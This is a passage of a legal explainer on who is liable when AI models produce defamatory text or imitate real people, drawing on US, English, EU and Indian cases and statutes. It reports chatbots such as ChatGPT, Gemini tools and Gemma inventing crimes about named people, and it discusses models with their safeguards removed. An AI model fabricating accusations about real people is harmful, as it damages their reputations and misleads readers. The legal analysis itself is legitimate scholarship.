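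English courts also consider how an ordinary reader would understand the whole publication. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a claim by two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* after a tabloid printed their faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had used the actors' faces without permission. The judges accepted that some people would see only the headline and pictures, but ruled that the article had to be read as a whole. Clear labels can therefore protect publishers in England too, although the legal scholar Robert O'Neil told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that satire has more protection in the United States.

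A claimant who wins in England may be unable to enforce the judgment if the person who posted the text lives in the US. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as US law does, or the defendant would also have lost under US law. Tarrick could probably meet the second condition for the forum post, but a claimant who relied on the Artemus Jones rule probably could not.

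## Who is legally responsible for what the model wrote?

Someone who knowingly posts a false accusation is liable for it, whether or not a model wrote the words. It is much less clear whether the people who supplied the model are also liable. No American court appears to have ordered an AI company to pay damages for defamatory output, and nearly every claim so far concerns a chatbot or search feature that a company runs on its own servers. The stronger claims depend on showing that the company ignored a warning. That argument is weak when someone runs an unrestricted model on their own laptop, because the companies a victim could warn cannot change that copy.

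### Why Walters lost

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT, a hosted chatbot with its safeguards intact, about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages Riehl pasted in. When he then gave it a link to the whole complaint, ChatGPT answered that it could not open documents, but after he tried repeatedly, it said the suit was about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it named as Mark Walters. Walters is a syndicated radio host.

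Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and knew about the real lawsuit, worked out within an hour and a half that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI anyway. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds.

The first ground was that the answer did not state a fact, at least not to Riehl. Riehl had received replies from ChatGPT stating that it couldn't read the document and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms included a warning about errors, and he had seen ChatGPT make things up before. Cason held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the accusation as fact, and Riehl himself had not believed it. This ground depends heavily on who the reader is, since a parent who asks a chatbot about Owen Tarrick, the invented chemistry teacher, has no board papers to compare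 with the answer.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut expert testimony that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to ABA Journal, Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, she reasoned, nobody could run a large language model, however carefully. Because Walters was a public figure, he needed to prove actual malice, which is harder to prove than negligence.

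Finally, Walters admitted under questioning that the answer had done him no harm. The law usually presumes that an accusation of crime causes harm, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted the presumption. Walters also couldn't get punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

A case built on such a weak claim gives limited guidance about stronger ones. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat liability, there is little left to sue over, and that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard that courts judge it by. A hobbyist who publishes an altered model could not produce the same evidence of careful work. But Cason declined to treat releasing a model as negligent in itself, and that reasoning would help the hobbyist as much as it helped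 OpenAI.

### Starbuck and the warnings to Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, warned Google before he sued. He complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, told him she had been unable to help, and resigned. In July and August 2025 he wrote twice to Google's legal department. He then sued over 22 statements that Google's AI tools generated, all in the ten weeks after those letters. The statements included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

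On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The opinion decided only that the case may proceed. At this stage Delaware judges must accept the complaint's allegations and ask whether the plaintiff could possibly win, which is a lower bar than in federal court. Google did not argue that the statements were true. It assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so that question remains open. Adams wrote that the motion did not call for a deep look at the new questions AI raises.

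Google's first failed argument concerned publication. The company said Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. He alleged that they had reached his children and colleagues, and that two people had approached him about output from a Google tool. He also alleged that Google's AI had generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constant fabrication. Adams answered that the court could not assume, before hearing evidence, that the AI's output was always false.

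The number is probably worthless as evidence, because a language model normally has no record of its output to other users and may well generate a made-up exact figure if a user presses for one. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck may later struggle to prove who read what.

Google also relied on its accuracy warnings and on *Walters*. Adams distinguished that case because Cason ruled after both sides had exchanged evidence, when she knew which warnings Riehl had seen. Nobody had yet shown which warnings Google's users saw, how prominent they were or what they said. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so a reader's scepticism, like Riehl's, would be less of an obstacle to a claim there.

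Starbuck will also have to prove that the particular people at Google responsible for the output acted with actual malice. Judge Adams had not seen Starbuck's two letters, but reasoned that they might have listed the same false claims and reached the people who police the output, and that those people might have done nothing although they could have acted. Adams also gave weight to an answer in which the AI supposedly confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like Starbuck, though that answer deserves no more trust than the user count.

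The letters are much better evidence. If they quoted a specific accusation and Google let its tools keep repeating it, Starbuck has evidence that Walters lacked. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, suggested that continuing after such notice might be enough to show actual malice. But the 22 statements differ considerably, and Google could not have learned from a letter about an invented sexual assault that its model would invent a shooting two months later.

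### Claims with customers and repeated complaints

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, probably has the strongest facts of any plaintiff. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, included a claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales. Wolf River alleges in its complaint that no such lawsuit existed and that none of the pages Google cited mentioned one. Sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land. One customer dropped a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive assured him the report was false. Wolf River appears to be a private figure, so it may need to prove only negligence, and it can point to money it lost.

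No court seems to have ruled on whether Google is liable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains why the case has moved slowly. Google tried to move it to federal court, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for doing so. The 30 days began with a letter in which Wolf River claimed losses of $24.7 million for 2024 alone. Wolf River has since estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million.

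James Keene's case against Google depends more directly on notice. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He says AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that Google apologised privately after he complained in 2025. A federal judge let part of the claim proceed in September 2026. Keene added newer statements to the suit the following month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). In June 2026, a year after his complaint, an Overview allegedly repeated that he was serving life without parole. In September another allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The June statement is better evidence of malice, because Google already knew that the claim about a life sentence was false.

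There is still little case law. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) counted the eighth and ninth American suits of this kind. Both allege that summaries overstated real accusations in published documents, a complaint more familiar from suits against newspapers. Starbuck also sued Meta over its chatbot, but they settled in August 2025, before any ruling.

### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

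None of these suits required a judge to consider a model that people can download. Senator Marsha Blackburn's complaint about Gemma, Google's open-weight model, came closest to raising the issue. On 30 October 2025, she wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma's answer to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" (Blackburn, 2025).

Gemma had replied with a story about Blackburn's campaign for the Tennessee state senate, which it dated to 1987 instead of 1998. In the story, a state trooper said she had pressured him to get her prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. There was no such accusation, and the news articles Gemma linked to did not exist. Blackburn also said that Gemma had generated false claims that Starbuck was accused of child rape and that she had defended him. She told Google, "Shut it down until you can control it,"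 and called the output defamation rather than a harmless hallucination.

Google then withdrew Gemma from AI Studio but not from its programming interface. The model still had its safeguards, and it invented material in response to an ordinary factual question. The episode is not evidence about liability, because Blackburn wrote a letter and did not sue. She also did not say in the letter whether the model was running on Google's servers or on someone's own computer, which would matter a great deal in court.

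The *Starbuck* opinion leaves open who is responsible when Gemma generates a false accusation of a crime on a machine that Google does not control, because it treats Gemma as one more Google service. Adams follows the complaint in describing Gemma as a "chatbot" powered by Gemini, and then refers to all of Google's tools as "Google AI". Gemma is a separate family of open-weight models.

### Is generated text someone else's content?

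American websites usually defend against defamation claims with Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that this protection applies even after the victim has complained. If someone posts the false story about Tarrick on a forum, Tarrick can sue the poster but generally can't sue the forum for leaving it up.

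The protection does not cover content that the service helps to create. The statute treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. For generated text, the dispute is over whether running a model makes a company at least partly responsible for creating or developing what the model writes.

Supporters of immunity compare a model to a search engine. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search extract had run together text from two court cases, making Colin O'Kroley seem connected with indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only displayed other people's words. Jess Miers, a lawyer who defended immunity for ChatGPT in 2023, argued that a model likewise depends on the user's prompt and on text that others wrote.

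This comparison is weak when the model invents the accusation. Every word in the O'Kroley extract came from an existing page, but nobody had written that Wolf River faced a lawsuit. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have taken the same view. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though remarks at a hearing are not binding. Neither Google's three arguments to Adams nor Cason's three grounds in *Walters* included Section 230. Companies may lack confidence in the defence or be saving it for later.

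The case for immunity is stronger when the user supplies the false claim. If somebody types "write a news report that Owen Tarrick stole $9,000 from the class trip", the accusation comes from the user, and the model adds only a date and some quotations. The operator of an uncensored chat service could argue that nothing it added made the text defamatory. Tarrick could reply that people believed the accusation because of the convincing details. No court seems to have decided between these arguments. They matter more for unrestricted models than the arguments about hallucination, because such models are mainly meant to write what users tell them to.

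### How can a company be at fault for a sentence nobody wrote?

If Section 230 doesn't apply, the claimant still has to prove fault, even though no employee chose the words. The most influential answer to this problem is *Large Libel Models?* (2023), by the law professor Eugene Volokh. He argues that if a public figure tells the company that its model is attributing a particular invented crime to them, and the company lets the model continue, it does so knowing the statement is false. A private person might also show that the company designed the model negligently, for example because the model presents made-up quotations as real and nothing checks them against a source.

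Volokh does not think that general warnings defeat defamation claims. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes him comparing the models' output to gossip, which can be "quite damaging" even though people know it is unreliable. Cason gave warnings more weight, but the reader in her case knew not to rely on the output. Someone deciding whether to hire a solar company has little reason to investigate further when they can easily find another installer online.

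Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley agree that AI companies should not have blanket immunity, but they are less confident that claims will succeed. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), they argue that both Section 230 immunity and fault depend on technical details. A company whose system copies a source word for word has a better claim to immunity than one whose system composes a summary. To establish fault, the claimant has to find a person whose knowledge or carelessness counts, because a model has no intentions of its own. They also want judges to consider, before ruling, that holding a company liable for one design and not another will influence what engineers build.

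Notice also works less neatly in practice than in Volokh's account. A model can express the same accusation in many ways, and a filter that catches one may miss another. A cruder solution is to block the person's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually helped expose it. His case is the first in Browning's (2026) survey, *Libel by Chatbot?*. A name filter stops the false claim, but it also blocks true answers and affects everyone else with the same name.

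Nina Brown, a communications law scholar, has proposed treating a defamatory chatbot as a defective product, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove anyone's state of mind. This approach would suit a hosted chatbot better than an altered open model. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that someone substantially changed the product after it left their control, and removing a model's safeguards looks like a substantial change.

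### Who along the chain could Tarrick sue?

The user who posts the story about Tarrick has the weakest defence, because he asked for the lie and published it, and Section 230 does not protect his own content. A user who innocently passes on a model's mistake may have a stronger defence. The statute protects users as well as services, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the Supreme Court of California applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. A parent who copies a hosted chatbot's answer into an online group might therefore argue that the company provided the content, which would protect her but expose the company to liability. That argument is much harder to make if she ran the model on her own computer, because no company supplied the answer.

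After the user, the operator of a chat service is the best party for Tarrick to sue. Whether its model is open or closed, the operator can block a name or delete a persona bot, so it is in much the same position as Google in *Starbuck*. Different parts of a bot may need different legal treatment, however. James Florence himself wrote a description of the professor for his bots, so Section 230 probably protected the sites that displayed it. The replies that the bots composed from that description are harder to attribute to him.

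Choosing an unrestricted model doesn't automatically make the operator negligent. If the service's answer to an innocent question falsely accuses Tarrick of theft, he has to show that the choice of model made the false claim more likely, and removing refusals may not have had that effect. He has a better argument if the operator knew customers were using the service to write fake news about real people and advertised it for that purpose. A site that clearly presents every conversation as fiction is at less legal risk, as long as users don't copy the text elsewhere.

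The model host is much less directly connected to the accusation. It stores a file that somebody else uploaded, which is a typical Section 230 situation, and *Zeran* suggests that a complaint would not change that. The host can also argue that it never published anything about Tarrick, because the false sentence did not exist until a user ran the model.

The modifier removed the model's refusals deliberately, but that is a general act, and to hold the modifier responsible Tarrick would have to connect it to one story. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about terrorist content, the US Supreme Court refused to treat a company as an accomplice merely because it knew that some people misused its service. The modifier usually knows even less about particular users than Twitter did. Someone who trained a model on invented stories about Tarrick committing crimes, and then shared it, would be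 closer to an author of what it wrote.

The original developer can also argue that its version of the model might have refused the request, though it probably would not have refused to write a fake news item. Its better defence is that it released a general tool and took no part in writing the story. Cason's reasoning supports this defence, because if releasing a fallible chatbot is not negligent in itself, releasing the weights of a fallible model probably isn't either. A developer that also runs the model for customers, as Google did with Gemma, is an operator for those customers, and courts will probably treat it as one.

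### Warnings that cannot reach the copies

Suppose Tarrick discovers that an open model regularly generates text accusing him of stealing from the class trip, even when nobody asks for it, and he sends the developer proof that he didn't. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can filter out the accusation the same day, and Tarrick has a strong legal claim against it if it doesn't. But the developer can do almost nothing about copies that people have already downloaded, even though it has the same proof.

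A court might ask when the developer published the statement, if it published it at all. If it did so on the day of release, it had not yet heard of Tarrick, and later knowledge doesn't make it reckless in retrospect. In *Bindrim*, the case about the therapist in the novel, the publisher was at fault only for the paperback rights it sold after the complaint. A developer may likewise be more exposed if it keeps offering the faulty file, or releases a new version with the same fault, after receiving Tarrick's letter. That risk would give it a reason to withdraw or correct the model, but doing so would help only people who download it later.

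The comparison with a novel is imperfect because every copy of a novel contains the offending passage, while a model may produce the false claim in one answer out of fifty, and only when someone asks about Tarrick. A court might therefore reasonably hesitate to call the model file itself defamatory.

Writing to the modifiers would help even less, because there are so many of them and they can't correct private copies either. Only the person running a copy can correct it, and Tarrick doesn't know who that is. A letter explaining that the claim is false would also be no use if that person wanted the lie, because they would already know.

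A rule based on notice puts more pressure on companies that keep control of their models than on those that give it up. This seems perverse, and someone who cares mainly about victims could argue for holding developers liable for whatever their released models generate. But that would be close to the strict liability that Cason rejected, and no developer could afford to insure every sentence that every copy might produce. It would also do little about hostile users, who can already be sued if anyone can find them. The notice rule is probably right for hosted services. For private copies, the only realistic claim seems to be against whoever publishes the text, and that depends on the victim being able to identify the publisher.

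### European courts and data protection

European courts have been quicker to treat generated text as the company's own. In September 2025 a Hamburg court held xAI responsible for a false claim that its chatbot Grok had posted from its own account on X. Grok had said that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, took taxpayers' money. The court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating the claim. This was an interim order, which a court can grant without a full trial.

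In 2026 a Munich court reached a similar result against Google. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to searches for two local publishers, and people who searched that way got an AI Overview saying the companies were known for dubious practices. The system had confused them with other firms. UTS (2026) reports that the court found Google directly responsible and issued a temporary injunction. According to Security Management, the court also held that such output lacks the free speech protection given to a person's opinions. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

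A court order to stop repeating a statement makes sense for Grok's account on X or Google's search page, but nobody could comply with the same order for copies of Gemma on other people's computers.

English courts have not settled who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer. Inforrm, a media law blog, considers this one of the hardest questions in the area. It thinks Walters would have struggled to win in England too, because an accusation read by one person who did not believe it would not amount to serious harm. It also expects warnings to lose some of their effect as people come to trust AI more, so the reasoning in *Walters* may not last.

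Data protection law gives Europeans a different kind of claim, which doesn't require proof of damage to their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for correction or deletion. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a GDPR complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year sentence. The answer also included true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that a small warning about mistakes does not make false data lawful. In an earlier complaint, it said OpenAI had offered to block information about a person but could not correct it. Both complaints present noyb's arguments and are not rulings.

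It is uncertain how far such claims apply to an open model. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, since it contains only numerical patterns. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, said later that year that the answer depends on the model. If a model's weights contain personal data about Holmen, the developer and perhaps the host have duties towards him. Otherwise, he has a claim only against whoever generates or spreads the text.

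The EU Court of Justice has been strict with sites that publish such text. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in its advertisements. Before publishing an advertisement, it had to check whether the advertisement contained sensitive data, and whether the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. EU law usually protects hosts from liability until they learn of illegal content, but the court held that this protection did not remove the marketplace's duties.

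The advertisement was not AI-generated, as far as anyone knows, but it did much the same thing as Florence's bots. The ruling is therefore a concern for a European service that publishes persona bots of private people, and possibly for a forum where users post sexual stories under real names. It is harder to apply to a model host, because a moderator can see that an advertisement concerns a particular woman but cannot check a general-purpose model for everyone its users might later describe. The court also relied on the marketplace's commercial use of the advertisements, so it may treat a small non-commercial site differently.

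The EU's new product liability rules add little for these victims. They cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a damaged reputation. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which might help a victim with a diagnosis. The rules also exempt free open-source software supplied outside a business, so they probably don't apply to many hobbyists who share altered models.

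The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. Someone who has a model write about a neighbour and keeps the file at home is probably exempt. The exemption no longer applies if they post the text on a public website, because the EU Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing personal details to the whole internet is not a household activity.

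## Does using someone's name or persona in generated text violate their publicity rights?

Using someone's name or persona in a story shared for free usually doesn't violate their publicity rights. The right of publicity mainly stops people from making money from someone else's identity, so the strongest claim belongs to a celebrity whose name sells subscriptions to a persona bot. A private person has the weakest claim, even though such a bot may harm them far more. Recent American legislation focuses on copied voices and faces and hardly covers text.

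The leading American cases concern drawings, comics, television and video games. The courts looked at what the defendant made and how he used it, so their reasoning should apply to text from an unrestricted model. An Indian court has dealt with a sexual chatbot that imitated a film star, but users accessed it through a website.

### What the right protects

The United States has no federal right of publicity, and state laws differ. In July 2024 the US Copyright Office called the existing laws narrow and inconsistent and recommended a federal law on digital replicas, according to *No Fakes Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

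California has one of the broadest rights of publicity. Its statute covers the knowing use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. Judges have also developed a separate right that covers identity more generally. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that right to a Samsung advertisement that reminded viewers of the presenter Vanna White by showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a game-show board.

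A Michigan case from 1983 is closer to written imitation. Johnny Carson, the television host, sued a company that rented out "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. The company had used only the words that introduced him on his show, not his full name or picture, but the Sixth Circuit still ruled that it had exploited his identity. By that reasoning, a company selling a chatbot that greets users with Marta Quell's catchphrase might infringe her publicity rights without naming her.

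Other states offer less protection. New York's statute applies to uses for advertising or trade. Pennsylvania and Ohio protect a name or likeness only if it has commercial value, which excludes most people who have never been paid for the use of theirs.

### Why stories are usually exempt

American courts were once less tolerant of fiction about real people. *The Lives of Others* (Stubbs, 2023) describes a naval telegraph operator who sued a film company in 1913 for re-enacting a collision between two steamships. He won, partly because the court thought the film was meant to amuse rather than instruct. Two years later, the US Supreme Court held that films were a business without free-speech protection. It reversed itself in 1952, and courts now generally protect films and novels about real people even though they are sold commercially.

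Nobody in the United States owns their life story. Film companies often pay people for permission to portray them, but Stubbs explains that the contract is essentially the person's promise not to sue. In 1997 a California appeals court said this custom proved only that a small payment was cheaper than defending a meritless lawsuit.

In New York, a largely invented account presented as a true biography can lose the exemption. Chris Porco sued the Lifetime channel over a television film about his murder case, and a court dismissed his claim in 2021. The court gave weight to a notice telling viewers that the film was a dramatisation with some fictionalised events. A similar label could help the author of a generated story.

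### The transformative-use test

In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court set out a test to separate protected art from unlicensed merchandise. Gary Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges, a comedy trio, in charcoal and sold the picture on prints and T-shirts. The court asked whether the celebrities' likeness was raw material for something new or was itself the substance of the work. It found the drawing skilful but literal, and upheld an award of $75,000 to the company that owned the rights.

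For close cases, the court also suggested asking whether the work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame. If its value comes from the artist's skill or reputation, the celebrity normally has no claim. The court stressed that the right is economic and does not let celebrities censor unflattering portrayals.

*Winter v. DC Comics* (2003) applied the transformative use test to half-worm comic book villains based on the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. The villains shared the brothers' first names, long white hair and pale skin. The court ruled for the publisher because the brothers were only raw material for a fantastical story, and a fan who wanted pictures of them would not buy the comic as a substitute. The court considered it irrelevant whether the comic was a parody or whether the brothers found it insulting.

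Realistic fiction is harder to fit into this test. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued FX for portraying her without permission in the 2017 series *Feud*. The trial judge let her case proceed because FX had tried to make the portrayal as lifelike as possible, and so had not transformed her. That reasoning would have threatened almost every biographical drama.

A California appeals court reversed the decision in 2018. De Havilland's character appeared for less than 17 minutes of a 392-minute series, and the court attributed the programme's value mainly to its writing, acting and production. It also held that film-makers do not need permission to portray a real person, whether famous or unknown.

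Courts have been stricter with video games than with dramas. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit let college athletes pursue a claim over a game that showed realistic versions of them playing their own sport. The dissenting judge, whom Lantagne quotes, warned that without its historical characters the film *Midnight in Paris* would be a dull domestic quarrel. It is odd that realism counts against a game but not a drama. Perhaps this is because customers pay to control the imitation in a game, whereas a drama uses it to tell a story.

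Under *Comedy III*, a court asks whether the work has become mainly the defendant's own expression. This is harder to answer for generated text, because someone who types one sentence and receives a 3,000-word story about Quell has supplied little of the expression. A court could decide that only the finished text matters, since that is what readers receive, or that a user can't take credit for a machine's creativity. For a free story, a court seems more likely to consider only the finished text, because it rarely needs to apply the test to such stories.

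### From a free story to a paid bot

Suppose a fan uses an unrestricted model to write a romance about Harry Styles and posts it for free. Many state laws would not apply, because the fan has sold nothing and has not suggested that Styles endorses anything. If one did apply, the story would probably count as protected expression. The de Havilland decision makes this more likely, even for a story that does not put Styles in an invented setting. Charging for the story would not remove the protection, since novels are protected even when they are sold. The risk rises if the fan puts Styles's face on the cover in a way that implies he approved the story.

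Explicit sex in a story probably makes little difference to this analysis. The story may badly embarrass Styles, but the right of publicity protects the market for his identity, and a story on a fan site does almost no harm to that market.

A paid persona bot is much riskier. Suppose a company charges $10 a month to chat with "Harry Styles" and advertises the bot under his name. Customers subscribe because of the name, and the imitation is most of what they get. Styles could license a bot himself, so the company may also be taking a sale from him. Publicity rights are meant to prevent this economic harm, and he would have a strong argument even if the bot used no pictures or recordings of him.

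The company could reply that conversation is also expression, and that each user turns the character into something new. This reply is more convincing for a bot that casts Styles as a detective in 1920s Paris than for one that chats as Styles about his tour. But even the detective bot may sell mainly because of his fame. No American court appears to have ruled on a publicity rights claim over a text bot.

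If users create the bots, the operator might invoke Section 230, which has an exception for intellectual property law. Federal courts disagree about whether state publicity rights fall within that exception. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that they don't, but the Third Circuit held in 2021 that they do, and let the Philadelphia newscaster Karen Hepp sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. A regional presenter like Quell would therefore prefer to sue in Pennsylvania, which is in the Third Circuit.

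Building the service on an unrestricted open model would not change the claim against the company. The model's developer and host have a stronger defense because neither used Styles's name to sell anything. A fan who runs the same persona at home also sells nothing, and one private conversation does not reduce demand for a licensed bot.

### Why a private person has the weakest claim

When James Florence impersonated a professor, strangers came to her house, and she suffered far more than a singer is likely to suffer from an unauthorised bot. Publicity law would still probably have given her little help. Massachusetts, where she lived, has a statute against using someone's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade, but Florence was harassing her, not selling anything. The platforms ran their bots as a business, but hardly anyone would have signed up because of her name.

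Private people can sue under some states' publicity laws. California sets minimum damages of $750, which helps someone whose identity has no market price. But the plaintiff must show that the defendant used her name or likeness on a product or to sell something. An ex-boyfriend who makes a free bot of her has probably done neither.

The free-speech cases can also leave private people with less protection under the right of publicity than performers have. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit rejected a publicity claim by Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal sergeant who said the main character of *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. The court reasoned that, unlike a performer, Sarver had not invested in a marketable identity, so the state had less reason to restrict a film to protect him.

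This is less perverse than it sounds, because the right of publicity was never a remedy for fear or humiliation. A celebrity's damages can be measured by what a licence would have cost. A licence to use the professor's identity would have cost almost nothing, and that price is unrelated to what the bots did to her.

An older privacy claim, appropriation, may suit her better in some states. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, extends it to people who use a name or likeness for their own non-commercial benefit, and its examples include impersonation. She would have to persuade a court that the satisfaction of tormenting someone counts as a benefit. The claim would be much weaker against a user who talks privately to a bot that imitates her on his own computer.

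### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, responded to AI imitations of musicians. It extended the state's earlier law from unauthorised uses in advertising to any "commercial use", according to Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024). Names fall under this commercial provision, which Morrison Foerster describes as covering the use of a name, photograph, voice or likeness for purposes such as advertising, fundraising or selling products. A company that used a singer's name to sell a text bot could therefore be liable.

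Another provision of the ELVIS Act does not require a commercial purpose. It covers anyone who makes a person's "voice or likeness" available to the public knowing that the person has not authorised it (Right of Publicity Roadmap, *Redline Elvis Act*, 2024). The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks a non-commercial deepfake could lead to liability. But the provision leaves out names, the act treats a voice as a sound, and a likeness is ordinarily an image, so a purely written imitation of the professor would probably fall outside it. She would have a much better claim if the bot spoke aloud in a copy of her voice.

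The act also covers some toolmakers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) read this part as aimed at those responsible for AI models or platforms that let users create audio tracks. The wording it quoted covered tools mainly for producing "an individual's photograph, voice, or likeness" without permission. The enacted text (Tennessee General Assembly, *Tennessee 2023 HB2091 Chaptered*) is narrower and applies only if the tool's primary purpose is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual" and the supplier knows the person has not authorised this.

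Someone who shares a program for cloning one country singer's voice is an obvious target, but someone who shares a general text model is not, even if the model has no safeguards, because it can write about anyone and produces no sound or pictures. Tools that people mostly use to imitate a few stars are harder to judge because, as Wilson Sonsini notes, courts have yet to settle what "primary purpose or function" means.

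### The federal NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over digital replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), an announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. The bill would now need an ordinary vote or Cruz's agreement.

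The current text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) does not cover names or written imitation. It defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. The replica must appear in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. Neither the hotel story about Quell nor a text bot in her name fits this definition. A realistic generated portrait on the bot's profile page or a spoken version of the bot could fit it.

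In other respects the bill would protect private people well. Every individual would have the right, without having to show that their identity has commercial value. Under such a law, the professor could have sued if her stalker had cloned her voice for the bots. An individual who broke the law would owe at least $5,000 for each work, and a platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000. Platforms could not claim Section 230 immunity, because the bill would count as intellectual property law.

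Victims could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring an online service to identify whoever uploaded a replica. Owen Tarrick, the invented teacher, could use one to identify an anonymous forum poster who uploaded a replica of him, but not one who posted a written accusation.

The bill would make toolmakers liable only for products designed primarily to replicate "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation, products promoted for that purpose, and products with little other commercial use. Makers of more general tools would not be liable for replicas that their users publish. This would protect the developer of an ordinary image generator, and probably a hobbyist who removes the safeguards from one, but not someone who publishes a file trained to produce one actress's face. Someone who made a replica and kept it private would not be liable, because the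 bill covers only replicas and products that people make available to the public.

The bill would let states keep replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including the ELVIS Act. State claims over names in written stories would also survive, because the bill overrides only certain claims about voices and visual likenesses.

### The Aishwarya Rai Bachchan order

Indian courts have gone further. In *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan versus Aishwaryaworld.com & Ors* (2025), Justice Tejas Karia of the Delhi High Court considered the actress's suit against T-shirt sellers, YouTube channels and a chatbot website, among others. Rai Bachchan said the chatbot impersonated her and made sexual remarks to users in her name. The website's address in the order looks like a misspelling of JanitorAI, one of the platforms Florence used. The order doesn't identify the underlying model.

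On 9 September 2025 Karia ordered the defendants to stop using her name, initials, image or other attributes without consent, whether for commercial gain, personal gain "or otherwise". He expressly included generative AI. The order listed the chatbot under the use of her name, so in this case a claim over text succeeded without a copied face or voice.

Karia treated personality rights as protecting both commercial value and the right to live with dignity. The second basis could help people whose names have no commercial value, though he discussed it in relation to a famous woman. Her lawyer had cited the same court's 2023 order for the actor Anil Kapoor. In that order, the court accepted that news, satire and genuine criticism are protected but said that tarnishing someone's personality can be illegal.

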